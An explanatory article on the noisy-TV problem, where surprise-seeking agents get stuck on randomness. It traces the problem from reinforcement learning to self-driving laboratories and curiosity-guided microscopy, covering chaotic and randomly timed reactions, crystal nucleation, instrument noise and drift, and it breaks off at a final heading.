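# The noisy-TV problem in curiosity-driven laboratory science

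## What is the noisy-TV problem?

The noisy-TV problem is a failure of machine-learning systems that explore by seeking surprise. Such a system earns a reward whenever it predicts an outcome badly, which normally leads it towards things it has yet to learn. If its surroundings contain something random, such as a television showing static, its predictions there stay bad however long it watches. The reward continues, so the system can get stuck there. The problem comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Most of the evidence comes from mazes and video games, but the same kind of reward can guide software that chooses scientific experiments, which also have random outcomes.

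### Why reward surprise at all

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward comes from outside the agent, for example as points in a game. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) notes that outside rewards are often "extremely sparse or missing altogether". An agent that learns only from points has almost nothing to learn from in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that researchers use to test exploration. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent acting at random there picks up the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and escapes the room once every few million.

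The usual remedy is an intrinsic reward, which the system computes for itself and which rewards surprise or novelty rather than progress toward an outside goal. The agent then maximises either the intrinsic reward alone or the outside reward plus some multiple of the intrinsic one. This works surprisingly well. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put agents in a nine-room maze with a single reward in the room furthest from the start. Agents with only that outside reward never found the goal, while agents with an added reward for surprise typically learned to reach it every time. They also ran agents on 48 Atari games with no outside reward, and these outscored a randomly acting agent in 70 to 75% of the games, depending on how the agent encoded the screen.

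Those experiments used prediction-error curiosity, an intrinsic reward equal to the error in the system's own prediction of an outcome. At each step, the agent observes its situation and picks an action, and a predictive model, usually a neural network, forecasts what the agent will observe next. The agent then acts, and its reward is the squared distance between the forecast and what it actually observes. The model then learns to predict that result better, and the part of the system that picks actions shifts towards actions that produced the most reward.

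The two parts work against each other by design. The action-picker sends the agent where the model predicts poorly, and the model then improves there. In a corridor that looks the same on every visit, the error soon falls towards zero, the reward falls with it, and the agent moves on.

### The part of the error that never shrinks

That account assumes that error falls with practice. Suppose the result of an action is y = g + ε, where g is the average outcome and ε is a random disturbance with mean zero and variance σ². If the model predicts f, the expected squared error is

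E[(y − f)²] = (g − f)² + σ²

The cross term drops out because each new disturbance averages to zero whatever the model predicted. The first term is reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty, which is the error that comes from having too little data and shrinks as data accumulate. The second is irreducible noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, which more data of the same kind cannot remove.

For example, a model might predict a coin flip, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, by averaging the n flips it has seen. The noise term is 0.25 and the reducible term averages 0.25/n. The expected error is 0.275 after ten flips and 0.25025 after a thousand, and it never falls below 0.25. If the agent can also pull a lever that always does the same thing, the model can learn everything about the lever from one pull. After that, a pull gives no reward while a flip still gives at least 0.25 on average, so an agent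 that maximises this reward will keep flipping the coin forever.

Real prediction errors have more than two components. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) use the standard division into noise, variance (how much the prediction depends on which data the model happened to see) and bias (how far the model is off on average, for instance because it is too simple). A curious agent should seek out variance, since more experience removes it, but the agent observes only the total error. Like noise, bias from too simple a model does not go away with more data, so the agent cannot tell the two apart. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues make the same point about poor learning algorithms and missing information. A process that follows exact rules can therefore act as a noisy TV if the model cannot represent the rules or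 the sensors do not record the cause.

### From 1991 to the television in the maze

Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, proposed rewarding a controller for every mismatch between its model's expectations and reality. In a second paper that year, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber described the problem with this reward. In a partly random world, the controller will concentrate on what is "inherently unpredictable" and collect reward even though its model can't be expected to improve. The paper proposed rewarding improvement in the model instead. In a test world of 100 states, some with random reactions and some with fixed ones, the model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search. The experiment showed that the new reward worked, but it did not show the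 old one getting stuck, because it compared the new reward only with random search.

Fifteen years later, Schmidhuber wrote in *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts* (2006) that the first version had "optimistically assumed" that a high error means the predictor is about to improve. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) describes an agent in front of a screen full of white noise.

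By 2018 the television was a common thought experiment, and Burda and colleagues tested it. They had not noticed the effect in their games, so they returned to the nine-room maze and added a TV, along with an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently when given enough time. Those agents also had an external reward in the last room, which a purely curious agent would not have.

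Within months, the problem appeared in an experiment that wasn't designed to produce it. For the random network distillation paper, Burda and colleagues trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge with a controller that sometimes repeated the previous action instead of taking the new one, a common precaution against memorised play. An agent with a prediction-error bonus oscillated between two rooms. Near the boundary, its model could not predict whether the next step would take it across, because the controller might repeat the previous action, so every step there earned a bonus. The team saw similar behaviour in two other games. This is better evidence than the maze because the randomness was a minor feature of the set-up and the agent found it unaided.

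### Noise that the agent sets off

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, distinguish a television that is already on from one that the agent switches on by pressing a button. The difference matters because a reward steers an agent only through comparisons between actions. Noise that adds the same amount to every action's reward doesn't change their ranking, though it may well obscure useful differences between them. But if only one action produces the noise, that action earns the highest reward available.

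Some curious agents avoid the first kind by predicting only the features of a scene that their own actions influence, so they ignore a flickering background. This defence fails against the second kind because, as Mavor-Parker and colleagues point out, an agent with a remote control does change the screen. More recent tests deliberately include this problem. In *CIG* (2026), the agent fully controls when a distracting pattern changes but has no control over what appears. In one of the paper's mazes, dropping an object gives the floor a new random texture.

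Choosing an experiment is an action in this sense. Software that picks the next sample or temperature controls when a new result arrives, but not the random part of that result. If results scatter more at one setting than at the others, returning to that setting is like pressing the channel button.

The game of Mastermind comes close to this situation, since each guess at the hidden colour code is a small experiment. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) compared agents on the ordinary game and on a version with one unreliable colour. Wherever a guess used that colour, the game replaced it with a random one before computing the feedback. A reward for surprise gave nearly optimal play in the ordinary game but did worse than guessing at random in the altered version.

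### Novelty without anything new

A curious system can seek quantities other than prediction error. A novelty score measures how different a result is from those already recorded. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), a testbed built on video games, computes one as 1 minus the highest similarity between the new screen and any stored screen. Learning progress, the successor to Schmidhuber's first idea, rewards a fall in prediction error, whatever its level. Information gain is the expected reduction in a model's uncertainty from one more experiment. In goal exploration, the system sets itself target outcomes and tries to reach them, without seeking prediction error.

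Novelty scores can fail in a way that is easy to confuse with the noisy-TV problem, which is attraction to the unpredictable. They can reward differences that nobody cares about, even when nothing is random. For example, if a screen counts upwards (1, 2, 3 and so on), a model soon predicts it perfectly, so curiosity based on prediction error stops rewarding it. But a novelty score that looks for exact matches rewards every new number, because it matches none of the earlier ones. Static can exploit both weaknesses, because each frame is unpredictable and also unlike every stored frame.

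Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove that both can happen in one small environment. A machine has an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with a display. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display stays off. Playing keeps the display producing digits and colours by a rule the agent already knows, but they don't reveal whether the alarm will ring. The agent can observe the alarm either way, so it loses no evidence by inspecting.

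A reward for rarely seen observations still favours play. Every strategy that maximises this reward over a scoring period of 64 steps or more skips the inspection, because a blank display soon stops being rare. A reward for surprising observations also favours play, because the colours are as unpredictable as coin flips. These results are theorems about the best possible strategies under each reward, and a trained agent might deviate from those strategies in either direction.

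Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced in the paper of that name, replaces the forecast of the next screen with a fixed, noise-free prediction task, so the error mostly measures how unfamiliar a screen is. Their agent did not get stuck between rooms. But once it had collected the points it knew how to get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, or getting on and off disappearing bridges. The team tentatively suggests that such dangerous moments are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience. If so, the bonus kept rewarding rarity long after the agent had learned all it could from the skull.

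### What changes in a laboratory

All of these agents ran in simulations, where a step takes almost no time. Most of the random network distillation runs used 1.97 billion frames of play. At one experiment a minute, that many experiments would take more than 3,700 years. The maze agents that eventually got past the television did so because the experimenters could let them run long enough, whereas a laboratory limited to a few hundred measurements could use them all measuring noise.

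Small budgets also make the trap harder to recognise. A single large error could mean either that the model has more to learn or that the outcome is random. The direct way to find out is to repeat the experiment and see how much the results scatter. The scatter gives an estimate of the noise floor, the error that even a correct model would make. But each repeat uses up an experiment that could have tested something new. Some measurements also destroy the sample, so the experiment can't be restarted from the same state as a game can, and the second sample may differ from the first.

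The other difference is that people read the results. A scientist who sees that the instrument has measured the same dull patch forty times can stop it, but nobody was there to stop the agent in Montezuma's Revenge. However, people can also mistake a strange result for a discovery, which a game agent cannot do, and a search that ranks its results by surprise will tend to put flukes near the top.

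## What in a laboratory behaves like a noisy television?

Laboratory results can stay unpredictable for several physical reasons. Some reactions are chaotic, some change colour at a random moment, and crystals take a random time to appear. Instruments add noise, and equipment drifts as it ages. Repeating the experiment helps much more with some of these problems than with others, and at least part of the outcome can be learned in every case.

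Chemists have measured much of this randomness carefully, but there seems to be no published report of a self-driving laboratory (automated equipment whose software chooses, runs and analyses experiments in a loop) getting stuck on a chaotic or randomly timed reaction. The expectation that one could get stuck is based on how the reward works.

### Chaotic reactions

A chaotic system follows exact rules, but tiny differences in its starting state grow until they dominate the outcome. The usual chemical example is the Belousov-Zhabotinsky reaction. Epstein and Pojman (1998), in *An Introduction to Nonlinear Chemical Dynamics*, recount that around 1950 Boris Belousov mixed bromate, citric acid and cerium ions, expecting the yellow solution to turn colourless once, but it repeatedly cleared and turned yellow again. Chemists often study the reaction in a stirred tank with a steady flow of fresh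 ingredients. The oscillations repeat regularly at some flow rates but never do at others.

Suppose that a forecast of such a reaction starts with a small error δ, that small errors grow in proportion to e^(λt), and that the largest tolerable error is Δ. The forecast stops being useful when δe^(λt) reaches Δ, which gives the prediction horizon

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If Δ is 1,000 times δ, the forecast lasts 6.9 units of 1/λ. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely raises Δ/δ to a million but only doubles the length of the forecast, to 13.8 units.

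Repeating the run doesn't help beyond that point. Each repeat starts from a slightly different state, and the gap between two runs grows as a forecast error does. Far past the horizon, a model's best prediction is the long-run average. Its expected squared error then equals the variance of the signal, and this error behaves just like irreducible noise even though the system is deterministic.

There is plenty to learn about a chaotic reaction within its prediction horizon. *One-Dimensional Dynamics in a Multicomponent Chemical Reaction* (Simoyi, Wolf and Swinney, 1982) reports that the reaction behaved much like a one-dimensional map, which is a rule that computes the next value of a single number from its current value. A simple example is x → 4x(1 − x), with x between 0 and 1. On average, a small error doubles at each step, so an error of 0.001 takes about ten steps to become as large as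 the whole range. A model that has learned this rule can predict the next step almost perfectly but cannot usefully predict the thirtieth. *Deterministic chaos in the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction* (Zhang, Györgyi and Peltier, 1993) describes models of the real chemistry with only three or four variables.

Chaos can also have predictable averages and arise under predictable conditions. *Confirmation of high flow rate chaos in the Belousov-Zhabotinsky reaction* describes experiments that reproduced another group's complicated sequence of periodic and chaotic states, at flow rates within a few percent of the originals. Changes in stirring rate, reactor size, temperature and the purity of the chemicals made little difference. So a model can learn which flow rates produce chaos, even if it can't predict what the solution will look like an hour later.

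Physics Today's *Experiment tracks the progress of a chaotically mixed chemical reaction* gives an example of chaotic mixing. Under a wide range of conditions, the amount of product rose along a single curve when the researchers plotted it against the number of electric field cycles multiplied by the average Lyapunov exponent, λ. Although λ limits forecasts of the details of the mixing, the researchers needed it to predict the total amount of product.

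The reward a curious system gets from the same reaction might therefore depend on how far ahead it has to predict. If it forecasts the colour one second ahead, its error can fall, which lowers the reward. But chaotic flow rates will keep giving a higher reward than regular ones if the system has to forecast far beyond the prediction horizon.

### Reactions with random timing

In a clock reaction, little seems to happen after mixing until the solution suddenly changes colour. The delay normally depends so reliably on the concentrations and the temperature that lecturers use these reactions as demonstrations. In 1986, Nagypál and Epstein described an exception, the reaction between chlorite and thiosulfate, in which these conditions don't reliably determine the delay. Chemists now call such reactions "crazy clocks".

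Epstein and Pojman show five runs from the same starting concentrations. For the first few minutes, the pH rises along the same curve in all five. It then drops sharply at about 3, 5 and 9 minutes in three runs and after more than 20 minutes in the other two. Nagypál and Epstein first assumed they had made a mistake. They tried to equalise the temperature, light, vessel surface, mixing procedure and age of the solutions, but the time of the drop still varied widely.

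A prediction-error reward would strongly favour this reaction over an ordinary clock. Even if the two slowest runs had taken exactly 20 minutes, the variance of the five times would be about 53 square minutes. A clock whose times scatter by 3 seconds has a variance of 0.0025 square minutes. A model that predicted the average time exactly in both cases would therefore still receive over 20,000 times as much reward from the crazy clock. The timing is random only in a narrow range of concentrations, so software that chose the concentrations could turn the noise on and off, like the maze agent with a button for its television.

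Epstein and Pojman's explanation starts with two competing reactions, one that makes the solution less acidic and another that makes it more acidic and accelerates sharply as acid accumulates. If a chance fluctuation makes a small region acidic enough, the second reaction takes over there and spreads through the whole sample. Stirring tends to disperse such regions before they reach the critical size. In sets of 50 runs at 500, 620 and 700 revolutions per minute, faster stirring made the delay longer on average and more variable. Without stirring, the randomness practically disappears. If the stirrer stops at any time after the first few seconds, every sample finishes reacting within 3 seconds.

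More runs don't make the next run easier to predict. But the distribution of times over a set of about 100 runs is reproducible, so a model can learn how its average and spread depend on stirring speed or volume.

Some of this apparent randomness comes from conditions that better equipment can control. *Imperfect mixing as a dominant factor leading to stochastic behavior* (Valkai and Horváth, 2018) reports 663 runs of a similar reaction, between arsenous acid and periodate. Under fixed conditions, the delay varied between about 700 and 900 seconds. The most probable delay fell from 944 to 798 seconds when the stirrer bar was allowed to wander around the vessel instead of spinning in one place. Adding the final ingredient at the centre of the vortex gave longer delays than adding it halfway to the wall. Valkai and Horváth attribute the scatter to pockets of poorly mixed liquid, where the reaction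 can finish before the stirrer disperses them.

Valkai, Csekő and Horváth (2015), in *Initial inhomogeneity-induced crazy-clock behavior in the iodate–arsenous acid reaction*, had already argued that the first moments of mixing determine how long each run of a closely related reaction takes. The most direct evidence comes from a doctoral thesis on that reaction. Valkai (2018), in *Crazy-Clock Behavior and deterministic kinetic description of the Iodate–Arsenous Acid reaction*, reports that at low pH and with excess iodate, the random timing stopped when a stopped-flow apparatus mixed the liquids much more efficiently. The scatter therefore had an unmeasured cause, meaning a condition that affects the outcome but that nobody records or controls. More runs with the old stirrer would not have reduced the error.

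This may not explain every crazy clock. *Spontaneous symmetry breaking* studies a reaction that jumps at a random time from a state with little iodine to one with a lot. It describes the randomness as intrinsic and suggests that the reaction might serve as a liquid random number generator. But the jump was more likely in some periods than in others, and the stirring affected when those periods came. Whether the randomness is intrinsic makes little difference to a curious machine that can't replace its own mixer, because single runs remain unpredictable either way.

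### Waiting for a crystal

Nucleation is the formation of the first speck of crystal large enough to keep growing. Sear (2014), in *Quantitative studies of crystal nucleation at constant supersaturation*, illustrates it with a computer simulation in which tiny crystals repeatedly form and dissolve in a liquid. After about 160,000 steps, one happens to pass this critical size and grows rapidly. Another run might take 20,000 steps or 300,000. In a real liquid, the speck is only nanometres across and stays near the critical size for nanoseconds, so an ordinary instrument can't detect it in time to give warning of a crystal.

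If the chance of nucleation per unit time is a constant k, the fraction of samples that still have no crystal after time t is

P(t) = e^(−kt)

The mean wait is 1/k, and so is the standard deviation. If the mean is 2 hours, about 39% of vials will crystallise in the first hour and about 14% will take more than 4 hours. Even a perfect model, which predicts 2 hours for a single vial, has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 2 hours. Watching the vial doesn't help much either, because one that hasn't crystallised after 4 hours is still expected to take another 2 hours.

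The average of many vials is much easier to predict. For 25 vials, the standard deviation of the average is 2/√25 = 0.4 hours. Sear suggests following perhaps 50 or more nominally identical droplets, and 50 would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.28 hours.

This precision is enough to find physical laws in very scattered data. Sear describes an experiment in which Duft and Leisner froze water droplets of two sizes at about −36 °C. The larger droplets had 17.2 times the volume of the smaller ones and froze 16.5 times as fast. Within measurement error, this matches a constant chance of nucleation per unit of volume. Brandel and ter Horst (2015), in *Measuring induction times and crystal nucleation rates*, compared waiting times in two solvents and traced the longer waits to a much higher energy barrier.

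The scatter can even be more informative than the average. Shneidman shows in *On nucleation statistics in small systems* that the steady nucleation rate equals one divided by the standard deviation of the waiting times, whatever size a crystal must reach to be detected. The mean waiting time also includes the time the crystal takes to grow to that size, so a system that discarded the scatter as noise would lose the cleaner measurement of the rate.

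A curious system rewarded for its errors in predicting single waiting times would favour the slowest samples. Even if it knew the rate k exactly, its expected squared error would be 1/k², so a vial with a mean wait of 20 hours would give 100 times the reward of one with a mean wait of 2 hours. The slow vial takes ten times as long, so it would give ten times the reward per hour. The system would drift towards small, barely supersaturated samples in which almost nothing happens.

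*Estimation of primary nucleation rates from nucleation time distribution data* (2023) notes that real waiting times often depart from the simple exponential. One likely reason is that crystals usually start on impurities, which vary from droplet to droplet. Suppose that half of the vials contain an active impurity and wait half an hour on average, while the rest wait 3.5 hours. The overall mean is still 2 hours, and the variance is 8.5 square hours. Knowing which vials contain the impurity would reduce the expected squared error to 6.25 square hours. A system can learn this difference only if it measures the impurity, because more timings alone won't show in advance whether a new vial contains it.

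### Instrument noise and weak signals

Repetition works best against ordinary measurement noise. If the random error of one reading has standard deviation σ, the error of the average of n independent readings of the same sample has standard deviation σ/√n. Averaging four readings halves the error, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth. In principle, a model can learn the true signal this way, apart from any constant bias in the instrument. But even after it has learned the signal exactly, its prediction of a single new reading will still be wrong by about σ.

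Whether weak signals look especially noisy depends on how the software processes them. A detector that counts photons has a random error of roughly the square root of the count, so a bright sample averaging 10,000 counts scatters by about 100, and a dim one averaging 100 counts scatters by about 10. In raw counts, the bright sample's squared error is 100 times larger. If the software divides each signal by its average, the scatter becomes 1% for the bright sample and 10% for the dim one, and the dim sample's squared error is 100 times larger. Rescaling can therefore determine which sample acts as the noisy television, and can make a nearly empty measurement look novel.

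Re-reading a sample removes only instrument noise, not variation in how the sample was prepared, which some reactions greatly magnify. Epstein and Pojman describe measurements on the mutant haemoglobin that causes sickle cell disease, whose molecules join into long chains. In one range, the reaction rate varies as the thirty-sixth power of the concentration, so a concentration 1% too high raises the rate by 43% (1.01³⁶ ≈ 1.43). A model would need each sample's actual concentration, because the intended one isn't accurate enough to predict the rate.

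The same reaction also becomes inherently random at lower concentrations. When it takes half a minute or more, a single starting event seems to determine the timing of the whole sample, and the timing varies between identical runs. At higher concentrations, many such events occur independently and the timing is quite reproducible. A system could therefore encounter both preparation errors and truly random timing in the same experiment, at neighbouring settings.

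### Drift and wear

Laboratory measurements drift as lamps dim, pumps wear and stock solutions age. Repeating an experiment several times in one morning can make this drift look smaller than it is. Suppose a sensor has random noise of 0.1 units and its reading also rises by 0.1 units per day. Twenty-five readings taken in quick succession measure the noise correctly and give an average with a random error of only 0.02 units. But they miss the drift, so a prediction based on that average will be wrong by about 3 units a month later.

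A model can learn a steady drift if its inputs include the time of each measurement, or if the laboratory regularly measures a reference sample that should always give the same result. A sudden change, such as a replacement lamp, is harder to predict but easy to learn afterwards. Without measurement times or reference measurements, errors that had fallen to the noise floor rise again, and so does the reward.

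Wear causes the most trouble when it affects only some experiments. If one of several pumps delivers less and less liquid, a curious system will keep finding new prediction errors for recipes that use that pump and may end up studying the pump.

Chemists who study randomly timed reactions take precautions against this. Valkai and Horváth prepared a large volume of each stock solution so that trace impurities would not change between runs, and regularly remeasured the arsenite concentration. Even so, the properties of a sample can change during an experiment. Sear simulated nucleation on a slowly dissolving surface and needed a different formula from the simple exponential that fitted an unchanging surface. By contrast, the chaotic states of the Belousov-Zhabotinsky reaction appeared at nearly the same flow rates in different laboratories with different pumps, so some outcomes are much less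 sensitive to ageing equipment than others.

### One run or the distribution of runs

| Source | Does repeating the experiment lower the error? | What remains learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Chaotic reactions | Not beyond the prediction horizon | The near future, the conditions that give chaos, long-run averages |
| Randomly timed reactions | Not for a single run, though better mixing sometimes does | How the average delay and its spread depend on stirring and volume |
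| Crystal nucleation | Not for a single sample | The nucleation rate and its dependence on volume or solvent |
| Instrument noise | Yes for an average, no for a single reading | The underlying signal and the size of the noise |
| Drift and wear | Only while the equipment stays the same | Steady trends, given dates or a reference sample |

Whether a laboratory system faces a noisy TV therefore depends largely on what it has to predict. In the nucleation example, a system that predicts one vial's nucleation time has an unavoidable squared error of 4 square hours on average. If it predicts the average of 25 vials instead, the error falls to 0.16 square hours, though it is still larger for slow samples than for fast ones.

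Predicting the natural logarithm of the waiting time sometimes helps more than averaging. If waiting times are exponential, the variance of the logarithm is π²/6, or about 1.64, whatever the nucleation rate. Every sample then adds the same amount of irreducible noise to the reward, so slow samples lose their advantage. Taking the logarithm wouldn't equalize the noise between a crazy clock and an ordinary one, because the crazy clock's delays also vary more relative to their average.

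If the system predicts a whole distribution but still earns its reward from single runs, each new result would remain as surprising as the first, as with the coin flips. To avoid this, the system would have to compare its predicted distribution with the results of a batch of runs large enough to make the remaining scatter small. With 500 vials, it could try 500 conditions once each or 20 conditions 25 times each.

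## Have curious microscopes been drawn to noise?

Noise drew in a curious search in one experiment, which used stored data with noise added by the researchers. The search measured wherever it expected the largest prediction errors. It chose noisy points more and more often, and ended up learning less than a search that chose points at random. Several groups have run curious or novelty-seeking searches on live microscopes, but there seems to be no published live test of whether noise attracts them.

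### One quick image, many slow measurements

Most of these experiments use thin films of lead titanate, a ferroelectric, which means it has a built-in electric polarisation that a voltage can switch. The film divides into domains, regions where the polarisation points the same way, separated by domain walls. In piezoresponse force microscopy, a sharp tip applies an oscillating voltage to the surface and the microscope measures how much the film moves. Scanning the tip across the film gives an image of the domains.

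Measuring how the film switches at one point takes longer. The microscope raises and lowers the voltage there and records the response, which follows one path on the way up and another on the way down, forming a curve called a hysteresis loop. Measuring many loops takes time and can damage the tip or the film, so the software measures only some points. It starts with the whole image, then picks a point, measures the loop there, and updates a model that relates each loop to the small patch of image around its point.

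The equivalent of the noisy television here is a type of patch. The software normally measures each point only once, but if its errors are large for patches that look a certain way, it will seek out more of them. It could keep measuring noise until it runs out of similar patches.

### A search guided by expected error

*Curiosity driven exploration to optimize structure–property learning in microscopy* (Vatsavai, Narasimha and colleagues, 2025) uses two neural networks. The first predicts a loop from an image patch. The second predicts the first network's error on each patch, and the microscope measures where that error is predicted to be highest. This is prediction-error curiosity, except that the software estimates its error before each measurement instead of receiving a reward afterwards.

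The team tried two acquisition functions, which are formulas that score the candidate points and pick the next one. The simpler one is

A = 1 − e^(−λ|L − (1 − β)|)

Here L is the predicted error, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, λ sets how strongly the score responds to it, and β runs from 0 to 1. The score rises with the predicted error when β = 1, and is highest where the predicted error is lowest when β = 0. On stored data, the β = 1 search concentrated on domain walls and defects, and its error on unseen points fell steeply. The β = 0 search mostly stayed inside the domains.

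The second formula, which Vatsavai and colleagues used for their main comparison, adds a reward for variety:

A = (1 − e^(−λn))C + e^(−λn)E

C is the predicted error, n is the number of loops measured so far, and E measures how different a patch is from the patches already measured. E is close to zero for a near-copy of an earlier patch, so at first the formula discourages the search from staying with one type of patch. This effect weakens as n grows because E gets less weight. For example, with λ = 0.02, E has 55% of the weight after 30 loops and only 2% after 200.

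Another detail of the method could make noise more attractive as the run goes on. The first network's errors shrink as it learns, which makes them hard for the second network to track, so the team divides them by their current average. Suppose a tenth of the points are pure noise, all errors start out equal, and the error on the other points then falls to a tenth of its starting value. The error on a noisy point would go from the average to more than 5 times the average. Its C would therefore grow while E lost its weight.

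This did not spoil the search in the team's own test, which used stored data. The search started with 30 loops and chose another 170. Over 100 trials (a figure caption gives 30), it reached a lower error than random sampling, and the difference was statistically significant. Many of its measurements were on domain walls, where the relation between image and loop is complicated but learnable.

The team also tried a version that explored partly by the first network's uncertainty, estimated by switching off random parts of the network and seeing how much the predictions changed. Overall, this version did no better than random sampling. But it had a lower error at the ten worst-predicted points, so at least part of the error there came from too little data.

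Vatsavai and colleagues nevertheless warn that the search could get trapped at points where the error stays high however much data the software collects, for example because they contain only noise. They suggest that a person could step in, that the software could make some of its choices at random, or that it could avoid patches like those it has already sampled once its error stops falling. The last remedy is close to learning progress.

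They also suggest the opposite response to persistent error, which is to treat it as a sign that a region deserves a more advanced kind of measurement. This makes sense if the image doesn't show what determines the loop, because another instrument might. If the region is merely noisy, the extra measurement could be wasted.

The conflict is sharper in another of their proposals, which replaces the first network with a physical theory so that the search finds places where the theory fails. A fixed theory doesn't learn, so its errors would never fall, even without noise. A search that treated unchanging errors as noise would leave the places it was supposed to find.

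The live run used a film with more complicated domains. When the task was to predict loops, the microscope took many measurements in the darker parts of the image, and the predicted error stayed concentrated in a few places. The team suggests the model might need more points there. Noise could produce the same pattern, and the paper reports no repeated measurements or random search on that film that could distinguish between these explanations.

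### Adding noise on purpose

Several of the same researchers later tested the warning directly in *Quality-Controlled Active Learning via Gaussian Processes for Robust Structure-Property Learning* (Chowdhury, Narasimha and colleagues, 2026). They took 1,225 stored pairs of patches and loops and added random noise to about 30% of the loops, in one part of the film. Each search started with 1% of the data and then chose roughly 140 more points over 25 rounds. The noisy area contained more than twice that many points, so a search could have chosen all of its additional points there.

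The table gives the average final error over 30 trials. The team calculated it only on points without added noise, so it measures how well each search learned the real relation between images and loops.

| Search | Error predicting loops from images | Error predicting images from loops |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0355 | 0.0256 |
| Curious | 0.0394 | 0.0298 |
| Curious, with an extra training task | 0.0365 | 0.0311 |
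| Curious, with a quality filter | 0.0307 | 0.0208 |

The curious search improved quickly at first when predicting loops. It then selected a growing share of noisy points, and its error levelled off or rose. It finished 11% worse than random sampling. The noisy area therefore acted as a noisy TV, and measurements from it also corrupted the search's training data.

The earlier study found that curiosity beat random sampling on similar data without added noise, which suggests the noise reversed the result. But the comparison is indirect, because the studies also differ in other ways, such as how much data the searches started with.

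The search presumably found the noise because the patches in the noisy area looked somewhat different from the rest. The noise depended on position, but the second network works from a compressed description of each patch, not from its coordinates. Noise spread evenly over every kind of patch would have left the ranking mostly unchanged. But noise on a real microscope can easily be uneven, because domains that look different also give signals of different strength.

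The results in the last column are further from a real experiment because, when predicting images from loops, the search scored loops before choosing which ones to measure. This is possible only with stored data.

The quality filter requires researchers to know what a good signal looks like. At each voltage, the tip's response at different frequencies should follow the curve of a simple vibrating spring. The software scores how well each measurement fits that curve, predicts the score for the rest of the film and skips any point with a predicted score below 0.30 (1 would be a perfect fit). Choosing points this way beat random sampling by 14% at predicting loops and by 19% at predicting images.

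The curve describes how the tip vibrates, not how the film switches, so a loop with a strange shape can still pass the filter. A region that barely responds would probably fail it, even if the lack of response were the interesting result. The filter also assumes that neighbouring points have similar quality. The added noise met this assumption because it filled one area, but isolated bad measurements would not.

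### When a weak signal looks new

A search can also rank points by a novelty score instead of prediction error. In *Beyond Optimization*, Bulanadi, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) applied five such scores to 10,000 stored hysteresis loops from a film. The signal is strong in domains where the polarisation points out of the surface and weak in those where it lies in the plane of the film.

| Score | What makes a loop novel | Where novelty was highest |
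|---|---|---|
| Distance to centroid | It is far from the average loop | Out-of-plane domains, with in-plane domains in the middle |
| One-class support vector machine | It lies outside a boundary around most of the loops | Much the same |
| Nearest neighbours | It is far from even the most similar loops | One out-of-plane domain, with walls also fairly high |
| Isolation forest | A few random splits of the data separate it from the rest | Similar, with more emphasis on walls |
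| Local outlier factor | Its neighbours are packed more tightly than it is | Domain walls only |

Bulanadi and colleagues rejected the first two methods because both scored the in-plane domains as moderately novel. Loops there have a low signal-to-noise ratio, and the team did not want noisy data to count as new. They also rejected the local outlier factor, but only because it ignored the domains altogether.

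A score based on distance from the average can make this mistake even without noise. Suppose half of the loops have a height of 10 and the other half are flat, with a height of 0. The average is 5, so a flat loop is as far from it as a tall one. The flat loop counts as unusual even though half of the data look like it. The nearest-neighbour score avoids this because a flat loop has many flat neighbours.

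The nearest-neighbour score should be vulnerable to strong noise. If two loops have the same true shape and each of their T points carries independent noise with variance σ², the expected squared distance between them is 2Tσ². For loops of 64 points, doubling the noise from 0.1 to 0.2 units raises the typical distance from about 1.1 to 2.3. The score can therefore handle a weak signal if the noise stays the same, but it would give higher novelty to a region with stronger noise. Dividing each loop by its own height would create this problem in the weak domains by amplifying their noise.

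The team also chose the score using knowledge that a live search might lack. The team had a complete map of the film and knew which domains gave weak signals, so it could see which scores went wrong. On an unfamiliar sample, a moderately novel patch could be a weak signal or a real discovery.

The team then ran searches using the nearest-neighbour and isolation-forest scores, with 200 steps after 10 starting points. For comparison, they also ran a goal-driven search for loops with a large area. All the searches started with an error of 0.24 in predicting loop area across the film. The goal-driven search's error fell to 0.18, then rose to 0.30 by the end. The two novelty searches reached 0.15 and 0.16. In versions that regularly jumped to less explored areas, errors rose as high as 0.39 before also reaching 0.16.

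The novelty searches also collected more varied loops than random sampling did. The team measured variability as the standard deviation between loops at each point along the curve, averaged over the curve. It was 0.141 for the whole dataset, about 0.140 for 200 random points and between 0.15 and 0.17 for the novelty searches. Random samples differed from one another by only about 0.003, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

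However, a search could reach the highest reported variability by collecting noisier loops, without finding any new behaviour. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of about 0.1 to loops with a variability of 0.14 would raise the total to √(0.14² + 0.1²), or about 0.17.

The error figures are better evidence, because a search that collected mostly noise would be unlikely to predict the rest of the film well. They suggest that the novelty searches did not get stuck on noise, although those searches spent more time in the large in-plane domains than the goal-driven search did. Still, a goal-driven search isn't designed to learn the whole film, so it is easier to beat than random sampling, and the paper gives a random baseline only for variability.

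Each search measured 100 loops on a live microscope. The goal-driven search took almost no data in the large in-plane domain, while the novelty search spent more time around it. Variability jumped early in the novelty runs and then slowly declined. Without error figures for the live runs, we can't tell how much of that variability was real.

### Interested or stuck?

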